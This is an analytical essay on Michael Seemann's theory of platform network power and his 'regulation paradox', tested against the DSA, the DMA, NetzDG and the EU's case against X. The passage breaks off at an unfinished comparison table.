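# Michael Seemann on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and platform law

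## Who is Michael Seemann, and why does he see platforms as rivals of the state?

Michael Seemann, who writes online as mspro, is a German cultural theorist and blogger whose main subject is the political power of digital platforms. He sees Google, Facebook and Apple as structures that compete with the state over who organizes people's lives, more than as very large companies. His doubts about platform regulation follow from that theory.

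Seemann's book *Das Neue Spiel* ("The New Game", 2014) is about strategies for a world after the "digital loss of control". *Die Macht der Plattformen* ("The Power of Platforms", 2021) contains the full theory and is free to read under a Creative Commons licence. At a hearing of the Bundestag's Digital Agenda committee in December 2016, the chair introduced him as a journalist and blogger, and he called himself a humanities scholar with an interest in power, according to the *Kurzprotokoll der 78. Sitzung* (2016). When the committee asked him about competition law, he replied in writing that he had no legal training. His blog carries *Krasse Links*, a German newsletter of commented links that he hopes to live on. In issue 51 he counted €345.71 in contributions for the month, against a target of €1,500.

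Seemann set out the theory most compactly in his written evidence to that committee, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Interoperabilität und Neutralität von Plattformen“*, dated 12 December 2016. His answers to eleven questions from the members build on one idea, network power.

### Network power

Seemann defines a standard as any shared way of connecting, from a plug or a paper size to an internet protocol. A platform is a standard, or a set of them, that people reach over the internet. The more people use a standard, the more useful it becomes to each of them, because it is more likely to lead to the people, opportunities and audiences they want. This draws in more users.

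The book gives the usual formula, in which a network of n devices has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so five computers have 10 and twelve have 66. Possible connections grow roughly with the square of the number of devices, while costs grow roughly in proportion to that number. Seemann finds the formula too crude because it treats every connection as equally useful. When he wrote, WeChat and Facebook's Messenger had about the same number of users, but WeChat would have been of little use to him because he knew few people in China.

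Economists call this "network effects". Seemann prefers "network power", a term he takes from the legal scholar David Singh Grewal, whose 2008 book of that name is about globalisation and hardly about the internet. The economists' term describes a side effect of other people's choices, while Grewal's emphasises the pressure those choices put on people who have not yet joined a network. For Seemann, that pressure makes regulation a question of power.

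Grewal also divides a standard's usefulness into an intrinsic part, which is its quality, such as good software and security, and an extrinsic part, which comes from how many others use it. A newcomer therefore has to beat the established standard's quality and the value of its user base combined, so a messenger that is better only in quality will usually fail.

Seemann argues that a monopoly in a platform market amounts to a universal standard, which makes life easier, whereas the textbook view is that a single supplier is bad for consumers. Theodore Vail, the head of AT&T, made this case in 1908, when American politicians thought his telephone company too powerful. He argued that a telephone is worth more if everyone is on the same system. Vail had an obvious interest in saying so, but Seemann accepts the point, and warned the Bundestag that stricter merger control might, for some platforms,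 work against consumers.

Seemann still accepts the textbook warning that a monopolist can dictate prices, exploit people who depend on it, suppress competitors and block innovation. Having everyone on one platform therefore produces both the benefit and the danger, and breaking up the user base would destroy some of what users value.

Seemann's own example, TCP/IP, helps ease this tension. This set of protocols, on which the internet runs, is almost universal, and nobody owns it. Apple, Microsoft and Linux all implement it and still compete with one another. The benefit therefore comes from the shared standard, while much of the danger comes from somebody controlling it. How much control an operator has depends on the kind of platform.

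### Three kinds of platform

Seemann told the committee to sort platforms by how someone sets up and manages their standards.

| Kind | What connects the users | Examples | His advice to regulators in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol platform | Agreed standards that anyone can run, without a centre | Email, the World Wide Web, RSS | Already open; may still need rules such as net neutrality, the duty of internet providers to treat all data equally |
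| Interface platform | Hardware or software connections that a manufacturer defines | Operating systems from Microsoft and Apple, Intel's processors | Nothing new; existing regulation should cope |
| Service platform | One operator's central data processing | Facebook, WhatsApp, Uber, Airbnb | Concentrate here |

Email uses a standard that no single company can switch off, whereas messages on Facebook pass through the company's own computers. This gives Facebook the control to see what happens there, aim advertising at senders, forbid certain uses or shut accounts. Central processing also lets an operator try out new features quickly, which helps explain why services like Facebook became dominant. Seemann dates their dominance to the 2000s and says they concentrated power in a way that earlier regulatory efforts no longer fit.

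Some companies fit the scheme badly. Google's search engine processes data centrally, but most of that data comes from the open web, which any rival can search too. In 2016 Seemann therefore rated Google's network power as comparatively low and saw no need for neutrality or interoperability rules for search engines. By 2021 he was listing Google among the service platforms, while noting that the three kinds rarely occur in pure form.

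### When a platform matters

The committee also asked which platforms count as infrastructure. Seemann split this into two questions: how important is the social function that people pursue on the platform, and how much does the platform matter within that field? He thought that probably only politics could answer the first. For the second, he borrowed three thresholds from Grewal.

A standard is *visible* once people generally know it exists. It is *unavoidable* once refusing it has drawbacks, so that even people who dislike it have to take a position on it. It is *universal* once people stop noticing that it is a standard. In *Die Macht der Plattformen*, Seemann's examples are Twitter for a visible standard, WhatsApp for an unavoidable one, and the keyboard layout or the wall socket for a universal one.

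Seemann considers a platform relevant from the second threshold on. The 2021 book makes it clearer why this threshold is sensible. Hardly anyone feels pressure from a service they have merely heard of or resents the shape of a socket, but people who refuse WhatsApp notice that they lose touch with part of their social circle.

This is still rough as a legal test. It has no numerical threshold, and according to the book, the thresholds differ from group to group. To an eighth grader, Instagram may feel universal and TikTok unavoidable, while many adults have only just noticed either. A regulator who adopted the test would have to decide whose social life to measure. Seemann was also wary of declaring a platform "infrastructure" in law and imposing neutrality on it, which he thought could cement the state's dependence. This is part of what he calls the regulation paradox.

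### Two ways of deciding together

Seemann argues that these powerful companies are also rivals of the state by drawing on another of Grewal's distinctions, between two ways a group can make a decision.

A state's collective decisions are *sovereign*, meaning that a group which already exists settles on a procedure, such as an election or obedience to a king, and decides through it. A platform's collective decisions are *aggregated*. They are the sum of many individual choices to adopt a standard, made without a vote. Each person is influenced by those who decided earlier and adds to the pressure on those who decide later. The users become a group only through these choices. At the hearing, Seemann called the results "decision monsters" (translated from German) that now govern many areas of life.

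Seemann went further in *What Is Platform Politics?* (2017), an essay he first published in a German journal for socialist politics and economics. He argued that politicians who invoke their democratic mandate against platforms overlook that platforms also "generate a kind of legitimation" through collective choice.

Seemann's own book gives reasons to doubt that having many users gives a platform much legitimacy. It retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Daisy is free to leave her desert town, but she does not stay voluntarily, because she would die in the desert. Wendy is not free to leave her fenced town, but she stays voluntarily, because she has no wish to leave. The late adopter of a dominant standard is in Daisy's position. The first people on WhatsApp chose fairly freely and influenced everyone who came after them, whereas the last had little choice and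 influenced nobody. Seemann remarks that one could almost call network power democratic if it were not so unequally distributed. On that account, the number of people who use Facebook is good evidence of its power but weak evidence that they consent to it.

The rivalry does not depend on legitimacy, however. It depends on which structure is better at ordering people's lives, and here Seemann credits platforms with a series of advantages over states:

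- They already reach into large areas of social life and can regulate them.
- Geographical borders do not limit them.
- Membership is not exclusive, so joining one does not mean leaving another.
- They have more data with which to design and improve their processes.
- They react faster to changes in their surroundings or in what users want.
- They have technical and security expertise that he expected to become decisive for political power.

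He asserts these claims more than he demonstrates them, though the last has the most support. At the hearing he said that the safest way to protect members of parliament from hackers would probably be to give them and their staff Chromebooks, laptops on which nearly everything runs in Google's data centres. That would largely solve the security problem, but it would leave the German parliament relying on Google. He told the members that this kind of dependence was his greatest fear. He expected states to need close cooperation with platforms in the medium term and thought that each step would erode their sovereignty. He wanted the state to stop acting as referee and join the game itself, with open-source software.

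The 2017 essay has a better example of network power holding back a government. In 2015 the Chinese authorities wanted to get rid of a tool for getting around censorship on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. China has one of the world's strongest censorship systems and routinely blocks foreign services, but GitHub was an unavoidable standard. Blocking it, in Seemann's account, would have crippled the country's own software industry, so the attackers redirected huge volumes of web traffic at the site to force it offline.

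Seemann concedes in the 2016 statement that the big platforms respond to regulation from large, rich countries, because they see a country primarily as a market. He adds that the governments of small emerging economies often cannot even find someone at the company to talk to. "Rival of the state" therefore describes Google's position towards a small country much better than its position towards the United States or the EU.

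### What the 2021 book changed

The statement treats platforms mainly as standards with network power. The 2017 essay added access control, defining platform power as the combination of the two. Russian has network power because many people speak it, but nobody can stop a person from learning it. Facebook also controls access, since it can cut a user off from their friends.

*Die Macht der Plattformen* develops this idea by treating platforms as a form of social organisation in their own right, alongside the market, the state and the company. It also defines a platform more abstractly, as a set of choices made in advance that people have come to rely on and that makes unplanned connections between them more likely. The book distinguishes two levels of control. Level I covers the conditions for connecting, such as who gets an account or what a plug looks like. Level II covers the connections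 themselves, for example when an operator inserts an advertisement or quietly suppresses a post.

Seemann keeps the three kinds of platform but now distinguishes them by how much control they allow. Protocol platforms allow hardly any control at Level I and none at Level II. Interface platforms usually have only Level I control, and can lose it. For example, IBM opened up its personal computer so that others would write software for it, and within about a year Compaq had recreated the crucial connecting software without copying IBM's. The PC continued as a platform, with IBM as one supplier among many. Service platforms have control at both levels.

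Twitter's history shows why operators keep control over access to their platforms. Its early openness let outsiders build popular apps for it, which helped it grow. But when Twitter began selling advertisements in 2010, those apps could show users its content without them. From 2012 Twitter restricted outside access, requiring a special licence for any app with more than 100,000 users, and in 2017 it reported its first profit. Seemann concludes that openness helps a service platform grow but makes it harder to earn money. If he is right, operators will resist demands to open up because doing so would threaten how they make money.

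The book also makes the rivalry with the state look less one-sided than the 2016 statement did. Its running example is Napster, the music-sharing service that millions used around 2000. Napster's lawyers pointed to an earlier case that Sony won over its video recorders. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the comparison because Sony had no control over a recorder once it was sold, while Napster could search its own index for pirated songs and ban users. Courts ended the service in 2001. Seemann calls it perhaps an irony of history that control, not the lack of it, brought Napster down. This also means that courts can order service platforms to use the control that gives them their power.

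### The EU laws that came later

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates how online services handle illegal content and how the largest of them handle risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, sets conduct rules in advance for very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and further duties for general-purpose AI models. The EU adopted all three after both the 2016 statement and the book, which appeared in May 2021.

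## Why does he think regulation can strengthen the platforms it targets?

When a state puts a duty on a platform, usually only the operator can carry it out case by case. Seemann thinks this often leaves the operator with more authority than before. He calls this the regulation paradox (*Regulierungsparadox*), an idea he had already discussed in *Das Neue Spiel* in 2014.

### How the paradox works

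The Bundestag committee had asked how the state should regulate platforms that resemble infrastructure, and mentioned demands that they treat dependent services neutrally. In his 2016 reply, Seemann described a chain of effects:

1. The state imposes a duty and believes that it is taming the platform.
2. To fulfil the duty, the operator takes on tasks that normally belong to public authorities.
3. Because the state itself assigned these tasks, the operator's power gains legitimacy and reaches further.
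4. The state now relies on the operator to carry out its law, so it finds the platform harder to do without.

Seemann wrote that regulation "often" strengthens the platforms it targets, but he was open to some duties. The law could set standards for backup systems and security at important platforms, perhaps with stricter liability, and officials could draw up emergency plans with the operators. Such duties concern how a company runs its own systems and give it no new authority over anyone else, which may be why he saw no paradox in them.

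The statement also describes a second way rules can help large platforms. Attackers were hijacking cheap internet-connected household devices and using them to attack other computers, and Seemann considered stricter liability for manufacturers urgent. But the careless manufacturers were mostly small, low-cost firms, above all in China, so he expected regulation to benefit mainly the big platform companies. He recommended it anyway, so he was evidently willing to strengthen those companies in some cases.

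### The right to be forgotten

His main example of the trouble with enforcement is a 2014 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. A Spanish man wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove such results from searches for their name, unless the public's interest in finding them is greater.

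These requests go first to Google, whose staff weigh the requester's privacy against the public's access to information. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can turn to a data protection authority or a court. This illustrates the second step of the paradox, because a company makes the first decision about a fundamental right.

Seemann focused on where the judgment should apply. When he wrote, Google applied it to its EU services, but the results still appeared on its American site. Politicians were already demanding worldwide removal. He asked why Google should enforce EU law in the United States, and why people expect platforms to obey the EU but refuse censorship demands from Iran or China. Users can easily get around removal that stops at the border, but if it applies everywhere, a private company enforces European law in countries whose citizens had no say in it. Seemann thought the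 paradox was clearest in cases of worldwide removal.

The comparison with Iran and China works only as a point about jurisdiction. A court that balances privacy against free expression is doing something different from a censor, and a company can have good reasons to treat their orders differently. The Court of Justice later came close to Seemann's position on jurisdiction. In 2019 it decided that EU law neither requires Google to remove results worldwide nor forbids national authorities from ordering it to do so. Google still makes the first decision on whether to remove a result.

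### Why not order platforms to be neutral?

Neutrality means a duty to treat users and their communication equally. Seemann had three practical objections to it:

- **It is hard to define.** Even the EU's rules on net neutrality, which cover only the transport of data by internet providers, led to long disputes over details. He expected a definition for Facebook or Uber to be far harder.
- **It has side effects.** A neutral platform might lose the right to exclude users or restrict what they do, which would make abuse harder to stop. If it also dealt with a rival that had no such duty, the rival could exploit it.
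- **It needs the platform's cooperation.** Outsiders can rarely check how neutral a service is. The operator would have to supervise itself, and the state would struggle to prove a violation.

He had a more basic objection to the idea of neutral algorithms, for example in Facebook's news feed. Any ranking applies somebody's values, either the programmers' or the users'. In his view a neutral ranking would be no ranking, so the useful question is whether the selection is good for the person who sees it. Jürgen Kühling, a law professor, took a similar view of search results when he spoke for the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the German government on competition. In *Stellungnahme für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Plattformen“* (2016), he saw no sense in neutral results because filtering by users' preferences makes results better. He added that publishing a search algorithm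 would let website owners manipulate their rankings.

Seemann also opposed neutrality because of hate speech. He noted that German law does not ban racism or sexism as such, but platforms can ban them in their community rules, which a neutrality duty would prevent. He wanted platforms to take a clear political stance, and thought politicians could demand this but should not write it into law. In his view, the state should confine itself to criminal content, where he was willing to consider legally requiring platforms to cooperate better with the authorities.

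He went further when Petra Sitte, a Left party MP, asked about fake news at the hearing. According to the Bundestag minutes, Seemann opposed criminal penalties because people in a democracy should be allowed to lie, but he hoped politicians could require Facebook to limit how far false stories spread. This fits poorly with the paradox, because Facebook would have to decide what is true enough for a large audience and so gain more of the authority that worried him.

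Seemann thought neutrality duties worked best for companies based in the country that regulates them, as most internet providers are. For international services he suggested voluntary commitments or quality seals. Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023, which counts against relying on such measures. In *Musk, Techbrocracy, and Free Speech* (2025), a contributor to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog admitted having been wrong to argue that Twitter could not simply leave the code.

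### Why not order them to work together?

Seemann was more favorable to interoperability, the ability of outside products to work with a platform. He thought it could combine the benefits of a universal standard with competition, but he doubted the law should impose it.

His reason is what he calls *structural conservatism*. Network power already protects an established standard from better newcomers, and often only a company with network power of its own can push an outdated one aside. Apple did this by deliberately breaking compatibility when it dropped floppy drives, then CD and DVD drives, Adobe's Flash software and finally the headphone socket. Users complained each time, but Seemann thought these breaks served the wider system in the long run. He argued that a law requiring interoperability would have to forbid all of them.

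Heike Schweitzer, then a law professor at the Free University of Berlin, also urged caution at the hearing. She said competition law can already help when a platform shuts out firms in a neighbouring market, such as makers of add-on products, but not between direct rivals, such as two messaging services. To force those rivals to connect, she said, the state needs a special public interest beyond competition and must accept that their products will almost inevitably become more alike. She preferred standards developed by industry bodies, but warned that a standard set too early may lock in an inferior solution, while one set too late may come after competition has already been damaged.

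Kühling pointed out that people can install several messengers. He saw data protection as the real obstacle, because joining one WhatsApp group could mean handing over a whole address book. The Monopolies Commission's remedy was to make such services offer a paid version that collects less data.

Clark Parsons, who ran the Internet Economy Foundation, disagreed with all three. He told the committee that many companies voluntarily offer connections to outsiders, but that this is not enough without some guarantee. His written evidence, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Plattformen“* (Parsons 2016), contains the best answer to structural conservatism. It limits the duty to connect to core functions, so that platforms can still offer features that set them apart. Telephone networks already work like this, since customers of one company can call those of another.

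This weakens Seemann's claim that a mandate must forbid all strategic incompatibility. A rule that messengers must exchange basic texts would not have stopped Apple from removing a disk drive. But a mandate could still freeze the standard for whatever the law counts as a core function. The EU has since accepted that risk for chargers. New phones sold there have needed a USB-C socket since the end of 2024. The European Commission can update the requirement as technology changes, which reduces the danger, but a company with a better plug now has to persuade officials as well as customers.

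### Can a large market solve the problem?

Seemann still conceded that regulation can work. He reasoned that because platforms treat countries as markets, a large market gives a state network power of its own. Germany can always find someone at the platforms to talk to because it is Europe's largest market, but he thought it would struggle to enforce rules alone. He thought the EU was much better placed to do so and that international agreements would work best, although they were becoming less popular.

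This limits the paradox without contradicting it, because the paradox concerns what happens after a platform obeys, while market size affects whether it obeys at all. In the case of the right to be forgotten, the EU was large enough to make Google comply, and compliance made Google the first judge of people's requests. A powerful regulator could even make the problem worse if it uses its power to hand platforms more decisions.

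The concession contradicts what he told the members at the hearing two days later, that none of the players had listened to the state as referee for a long time. His written account of the EU's bargaining power is more careful and more plausible.

He also accepted national regulation for Airbnb, because housing and housing law stay within a country. He wanted to stop people from renting whole rows of flats and subletting them to tourists at twice the price, as had happened in Berlin, but still allow residents to let their homes over the holidays. Sitte had described an arrangement in Amsterdam under which Airbnb removed listings after 60 days. Seemann broadly backed a similar compromise from Kühling and wanted to work with the company on enforcement. Public authorities set the 60-day limit and Airbnb only has to count the days, so the rule leaves little to the company's judgement and adds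 little to its authority.

Kühling explained the disappointing results of regulation differently. He thought the existing rules against abuse of market power were adequate but authorities applied them too slowly. The Commission had opened a case against Google in 2010 over how it treated its own services in search results, and the case was still running. He proposed temporary orders during an investigation and a one-year limit on settlement talks, after which the authority would move to a ban and a fine. The later course of the case supports his view, since the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 and the Court of Justice confirmed the fine only in 2024. The paradox hardly applies to a case like this, because an order to stop favouring its own service gives a company no public task, but 14 years is still long enough for a market to settle around that company.

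### Testing the paradox on content laws

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) and the DSA both came after Seemann's 2016 statement, so applying the paradox to either law is an inference from his argument, not his own verdict. In the introduction to his 2021 book, which came after the NetzDG but before the DSA, he still described a similar dilemma. Platforms now had to solve problems they had caused, and Facebook and Twitter had to watch over speech. He wrote that people find this power uncanny yet keep calling on it. He thought the dilemma could be described but not resolved.

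The NetzDG fits the paradox closely. Kettemann and Heldt of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research explain that the law, which applied fully from January 2018, required larger social networks to publish reports and handle complaints effectively. Companies generally had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and faced fines of up to €50 million for failing to set up a working system. The law left the existing speech offences unchanged but required company staff to apply them faster than courts could.

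The DSA is a harder test. *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Schmid, Koehler and Koch, 2024) summarises its timetable: it became fully applicable on 17 February 2024, and earlier for the largest services. Peers (2026) calls the special regime for very large platforms and search engines its most prominent part. This regime covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas Seemann's idea of an "unavoidable" platform has no numerical threshold. Deciding which services qualify can still be hard. According to Verfassungsblog's *digital services act* page, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission then had to assess whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine.

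The law leaves many decisions to the companies. They are the first to judge whether a reported post is illegal, and they write and apply their own rules for legal content. The largest must also assess the risks their services pose, for example to elections and fundamental rights, and choose how to reduce them. The first two steps of the paradox therefore hold.

On the third step, legitimacy, the DSA adds conditions that Seemann's chain leaves out:

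| Who | What the DSA gives them |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Reasons for a removal, an internal complaint, and an outside dispute body whose decisions do not bind the platform |
| Independent auditors | A yearly check on the largest services |
| Researchers | Access to data from the largest services to study risks to society |
| The Commission | Power to demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines on the largest services |

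Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS's *DSA News Hub*. Much of what the DSA requires resembles Seemann's 2016 suggestion that platforms copy the state's traceable procedures, transparency and separation of powers. He wanted the companies to adopt these voluntarily, but the DSA makes many of them compulsory.

It is also doubtful that the law created this authority. The sociologist Dolata (2020), in *Internet*, found that platforms take on quasi-sovereign tasks through their own rules. Verfassungsblog's *Elon Musk, the Systemic Risk* (2025) also starts from the view that platforms already have a state-like role, and argues that the DSA gives the EU an opportunity to act. If platforms already govern speech, a law that recognises their power can still reduce it by letting outsiders challenge their decisions.

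The evidence on dependence, the fourth step, is mixed. Regulators rely on the companies for much of what they know about them. Julian Jaursch, a German expert on platform oversight, warned in *Vortrag bei re:publica23* (2023) that the national authority could recognise systemic failures only if it built up enough expertise of its own. But governments also depend on platforms for reasons unrelated to regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Reichweite reicht nicht* (2025) reports that the German government refused to give up the platforms despite growing criticism of X, arguing that it could not otherwise reach large numbers of voters.

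### The case against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It found that X had sold its blue "verified" mark without properly checking who was behind an account, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

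These findings concerned honesty towards users and openness to outside scrutiny, not which opinions X should remove. Duties of that kind give a platform no public task to perform. The paradox applies much better to the other part of the investigation, on how X deals with illegal content, because any duty there would require X to make more judgements about speech. The Commission had not finished that part when it imposed the fine.

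The case also tests Seemann's idea that market size is bargaining power. The EU did fine X, but it took two years. DiResta (2025), in *Europe's Internet Law Is a Rorschach Test*, reported that the EU had shelved an investigation into X until it had finished trade talks with the United States. Later in December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. Tokarski (2026), of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, describes the American origin of most large platforms as a growing source of geopolitical conflict. Seemann's account of 2016 describes bargaining between a state and a platform, but in this case the EU also faced opposition from the platform's home government, which has a large market of its own.

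## Which levers does he think would work?

Seemann concluded in his 2016 statement that regulating platforms directly brings more difficulties than improvements. He wanted the state to strengthen open alternatives and stop protecting established platforms by law. He also suggested measures that act on the companies themselves, which are harder to reconcile with his own warnings.

### Open source as a public alternative

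Seemann proposed that a public body award prizes or long-term funding to open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. He wanted only open source to qualify, so that nobody would have to trust the state and the projects could continue after state support ended. He also wanted every German authority to use open-source software and open standards. He argued that the state forgets it is one of the largest customers in the market, and that a complete switch would put all proprietary operators under pressure.

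He expected open alternatives to discipline platforms more than any national or European regulation. At the hearing, he cited the operating system Linux and the browser Firefox, which he credited with pushing competitors to open up and serve users better. Firefox is a fair example, since it took many users from Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had neglected.

According to the Bundestag minutes, Petra Sitte asked Seemann whether European carmakers should build a joint platform. He replied that phone manufacturers had all ended up depending on Google's Android, and that carmakers would become dependent in the same way once connected cars needed a common operating system. He recommended that they agree on an open-source one. The phone example weakens his case, because Android's core is already open source. Google's control comes from the parts it keeps closed, above all its app store and the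 services that many apps need. Carmakers who shared their code would still have to prevent one company from controlling such services.

The record in public administration is mixed too. Munich moved about 15,000 city computers to Linux, but in 2017 its council decided to return to Windows. A single city has to exchange documents with offices that use Microsoft's products, so Microsoft's network power works against it. Seemann's proposal avoids this only if most authorities switch. Schleswig-Holstein is attempting a larger switch, having decided in 2024 to move about 30,000 workplaces to the open-source office suite LibreOffice.

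The federal government has also moved closer to his position. Since 2022 it has paid to maintain widely used open-source components, and it has set up a Centre for Digital Sovereignty. The centre opened criteria for assessing public IT to consultation until mid-May 2026, according to FIfF-Kommunikation (2026), a German magazine on computing and society. The criteria cover how far public institutions can choose and shape their whole infrastructure, as well as the merits of individual programs.

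In *Die Macht der Plattformen*, Seemann expanded the idea into a "Public Stack", layers of public software that other countries and the general public could also use. He used Gaia-X, a European cloud project that began in 2019, as a cautionary example. He approved of the state's involvement and the choice of open source. But the project started with the top layer, before authorities had the skills and shared standards to support it, and had to bring in Google and Amazon. He compared this to releasing predators into an empty biosphere. He would start with Linux in public offices, then add shared software and interfaces, and build a European cloud last. He allowed at least ten years for this, which is realistic but gives a government little to use against a platform's abuses today.

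### Working with platforms without depending on them

Seemann thought states would have to cooperate with platforms but advised against regulating them, so Sitte also asked him what the difference was. He answered with the example of Google's Chromebooks and concluded that the state must build its own expertise with open source. He explained why cooperation is dangerous, but hardly how it differs from regulation. His later answer on Airbnb is more useful because in that case the company would help enforce the rules, so cooperation would be a way of carrying out regulation.

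Seemann also wanted stricter liability for the makers of insecure devices, and considered a quality seal. Neither would weaken any platform directly, but a more dangerous internet makes it more tempting for the state to rely on the security of Apple, Google or Microsoft. The EU has since adopted much of what he wanted. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and security defects. The Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for makers of connected products, most of which apply from December 2027.

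### Letting outsiders rebuild the connections

When the chair asked the experts for a Christmas wish, Seemann said lawmakers should first look for places where they make themselves the companies' accomplices. He meant copyright law, which protects the technical locks that manufacturers build into products. One of his examples is the modchip, a part that lets a games console run games its maker has not approved. Console makers use copyright against such chips, which also keeps competitors out of the market for games.

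Seemann wanted to relax these rules, lower the barrier of expensive patent licences and encourage reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates to build something compatible. Outsiders could then offer chargers or chat programs without asking permission, much as Compaq did with its IBM-compatible PCs. In the 2021 book he called this the easiest way to contain platform power. It has an advantage over a mandate because no official has to set a standard and the operator is not given a public task.

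However, it suits interface platforms better than the service platforms he wanted regulators to concentrate on. A console's maker has little control over what owners do to it at home, whereas a service runs on the operator's own computers. In December 2023 the company Beeper rebuilt the protocol of Apple's iMessage so that people with Android phones could use it. Apple blocked the app within days, which copyright reform would not have prevented, and Beeper gave up within weeks. German law already allows programmers to analyse a program's code when they need to make their own software work with it, so reform would change less than the modchip example suggests.

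### Someone else's news feed for Facebook

For service platforms, Seemann wanted to challenge the operators' control of their data. He considered requiring dominant platforms to let outsiders offer services based on it, such as an app that combines Uber's data with public transport. His main example was Facebook's news feed, which would work roughly like this:

1. A user chooses an outside provider.
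2. Facebook sends the provider the posts that this user is allowed to see.
3. The provider ranks them by its own rule, for example newest first or close friends first.
4. The user reads the result and switches provider if another feed is better.

Seemann argues that people can judge a feed only if they can compare it with others, and that competition would then limit deliberate manipulation. In the 2021 book he extended the idea to video recommendations, search results and the way ride services notify drivers. The table includes consequences beyond those he worked out himself.

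| Who | Gains | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | A choice of ranking, and a comparison that exposes manipulation | More companies see their data, and choosing takes effort |
| Their friends | Little | A company they never chose receives their posts |
| Rival providers | An audience without having to build a network | Dependence on Facebook's interface, with no obvious income |
| Facebook | It keeps its users and gets less blame for what they see | Control over attention, and probably some advertising income |

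The loss to users' friends is the most serious. In 2018 it became public that an app had passed data on up to 87 million Facebook users to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Most of them had never installed the app, but Facebook's interface had given the app data about its users' friends. A feed run by an outside provider also needs friends' posts to work, so it would be safer to run the provider's ranking inside Facebook's systems.

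Bluesky, a much smaller social network, already lets outsiders build feeds, so the idea is technically feasible. But Bluesky avoids most of the privacy problem because its posts are public. Outside feeds would also work against Seemann's hope that Facebook would limit the reach of false stories, because people who enjoy such stories could pick a feed that promotes them.

### Why break companies up between layers?

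Seemann thought that regulators should prevent vertical integration, where one company controls several layers that build on each other. He thought platform companies are always tempted to control the whole stack. In his view, as far as possible, an internet provider should not sell video, a search engine should not run a video platform and a social network should not produce news.

He would separate layers because this leaves network power intact. Dividing Facebook's users among three companies would cut people off from their friends. If Google's search engine were separated from YouTube, everyone would still be on the same search engine and the same video site. This separation would also remove a conflict of interest, since a company that owns both can profit by sending people from its search engine to its video site.

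This fits his view that search engines needed no neutrality or interoperability rules. If a search company has nothing of its own to favour, officials do not have to decide what a fair ranking is. But he was too relaxed about competition in search when he thought rivals made the market transparent enough to limit arbitrary manipulation. In August 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

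Ordinary merger control examines planned takeovers, usually most strictly when the companies are direct rivals, but it does not cover a layer that a company builds itself. Seemann's rule would cover a layer whether the company bought it or built it. He was wary of stricter merger control because combining platforms can benefit users. But when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the two services stayed separate, so users gained no larger network, while one company gained control of both. Undoing the deal would not have split either user base, so Seemann's objection to breaking up a single network, though sound, does not apply to a company that owns several.

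Mirko Boehm, who represented the Free Software Foundation Europe at the hearing, proposed a milder remedy in *Antworten auf den Fragenkatalog* (Boehm, 2016). He wanted different standards for running a platform and for offering services on it, even within one company. He criticised app stores whose operators could reject apps without giving reasons or facing outside review. As an example of the conflict, Clark Parsons told the committee that Spotify has to reach iPhone users through an app store owned by Apple, which sells a rival music service. Boehm's approach keeps the benefits of integration, but it also leaves companies a motive to cheat, so someone has to keep checking. Separation needs less supervision afterwards, but the lines are hard to draw. For example, Seemann counted YouTube as a content provider, though most of its videos come from other people.

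### Is this compulsory interoperability after all?

Seemann warned that a law requiring interoperability would hold back new standards. Yet in the same statement he considered ordering platforms to open their data, and suggested adding to section 19(2) no. 4 of the German competition act. At the time, this clause required dominant companies to give others access to their networks or infrastructure for reasonable payment if the others could not otherwise compete in a neighbouring market. The dominant companies could refuse only if they had a good reason. Seemann wanted the clause to also cover technical measures that keep outsiders off a platform.

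The section 19 proposal is compatible with his warning. It would apply only to dominant companies, let them justify themselves and not prescribe a common standard. Apple could still have removed the headphone socket, but might have had trouble if it had locked out other companies' wireless headphones.

The order to open data is much harder to reconcile. Outside news feeds need an interface that keeps working, so Facebook would have to maintain it and could not change it freely. That is mandated interoperability, and it carries the risk of structural conservatism he described. Facebook might also have to judge which providers it could trust with people's posts, which would bring back the regulation paradox. However, the duty would connect Facebook only to services built on top of it, not to rival networks, so it would constrain fewer features. Seemann called the order merely "conceivable"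 (translated from German). His position makes most sense as a preference for narrow duties over broad ones, although his sweeping claim that a mandate must forbid all strategic incompatibility does not fit that reading.

Boehm was more open to compelling platforms to interoperate. According to the Bundestag minutes, he said that interoperability had become a regulatory problem rather than a technical one. In his view, open-source software had largely solved the exchange of data, and the remaining question was whether people could access the data at all. Beeper's failure supports him, since its programmers solved the technical problem and Apple still blocked them. He added that many users do not want to leave a dominant platform, so rules must also make the platform treat them better.

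By 2021 Seemann had himself come to favour forcing platforms to accept sign-on services that belong to their users. Such a service provides one login for many sites, as Google's and Apple's do, and its members could bargain with platforms like a trade union. A strike would be difficult, because members who stopped logging in would lose touch with their friends. The EU now requires the largest platforms to let users log in with digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by the end of 2026. But these wallets are a government project and don't provide anyone to bargain on users' behalf.

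German law has moved the same way. In 2021 the legislature added data access to the section 19 clause, and a new section 19a allows the Federal Cartel Office to stop the most powerful digital companies from obstructing interoperability.

### How the levers compare with the DMA

The DMA's main duties have applied to the first gatekeepers since March 2024. The comparison below is an inference from Seemann's 2016 proposals, not his own assessment of the law.

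| Seemann's lever | Closest DMA rule | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
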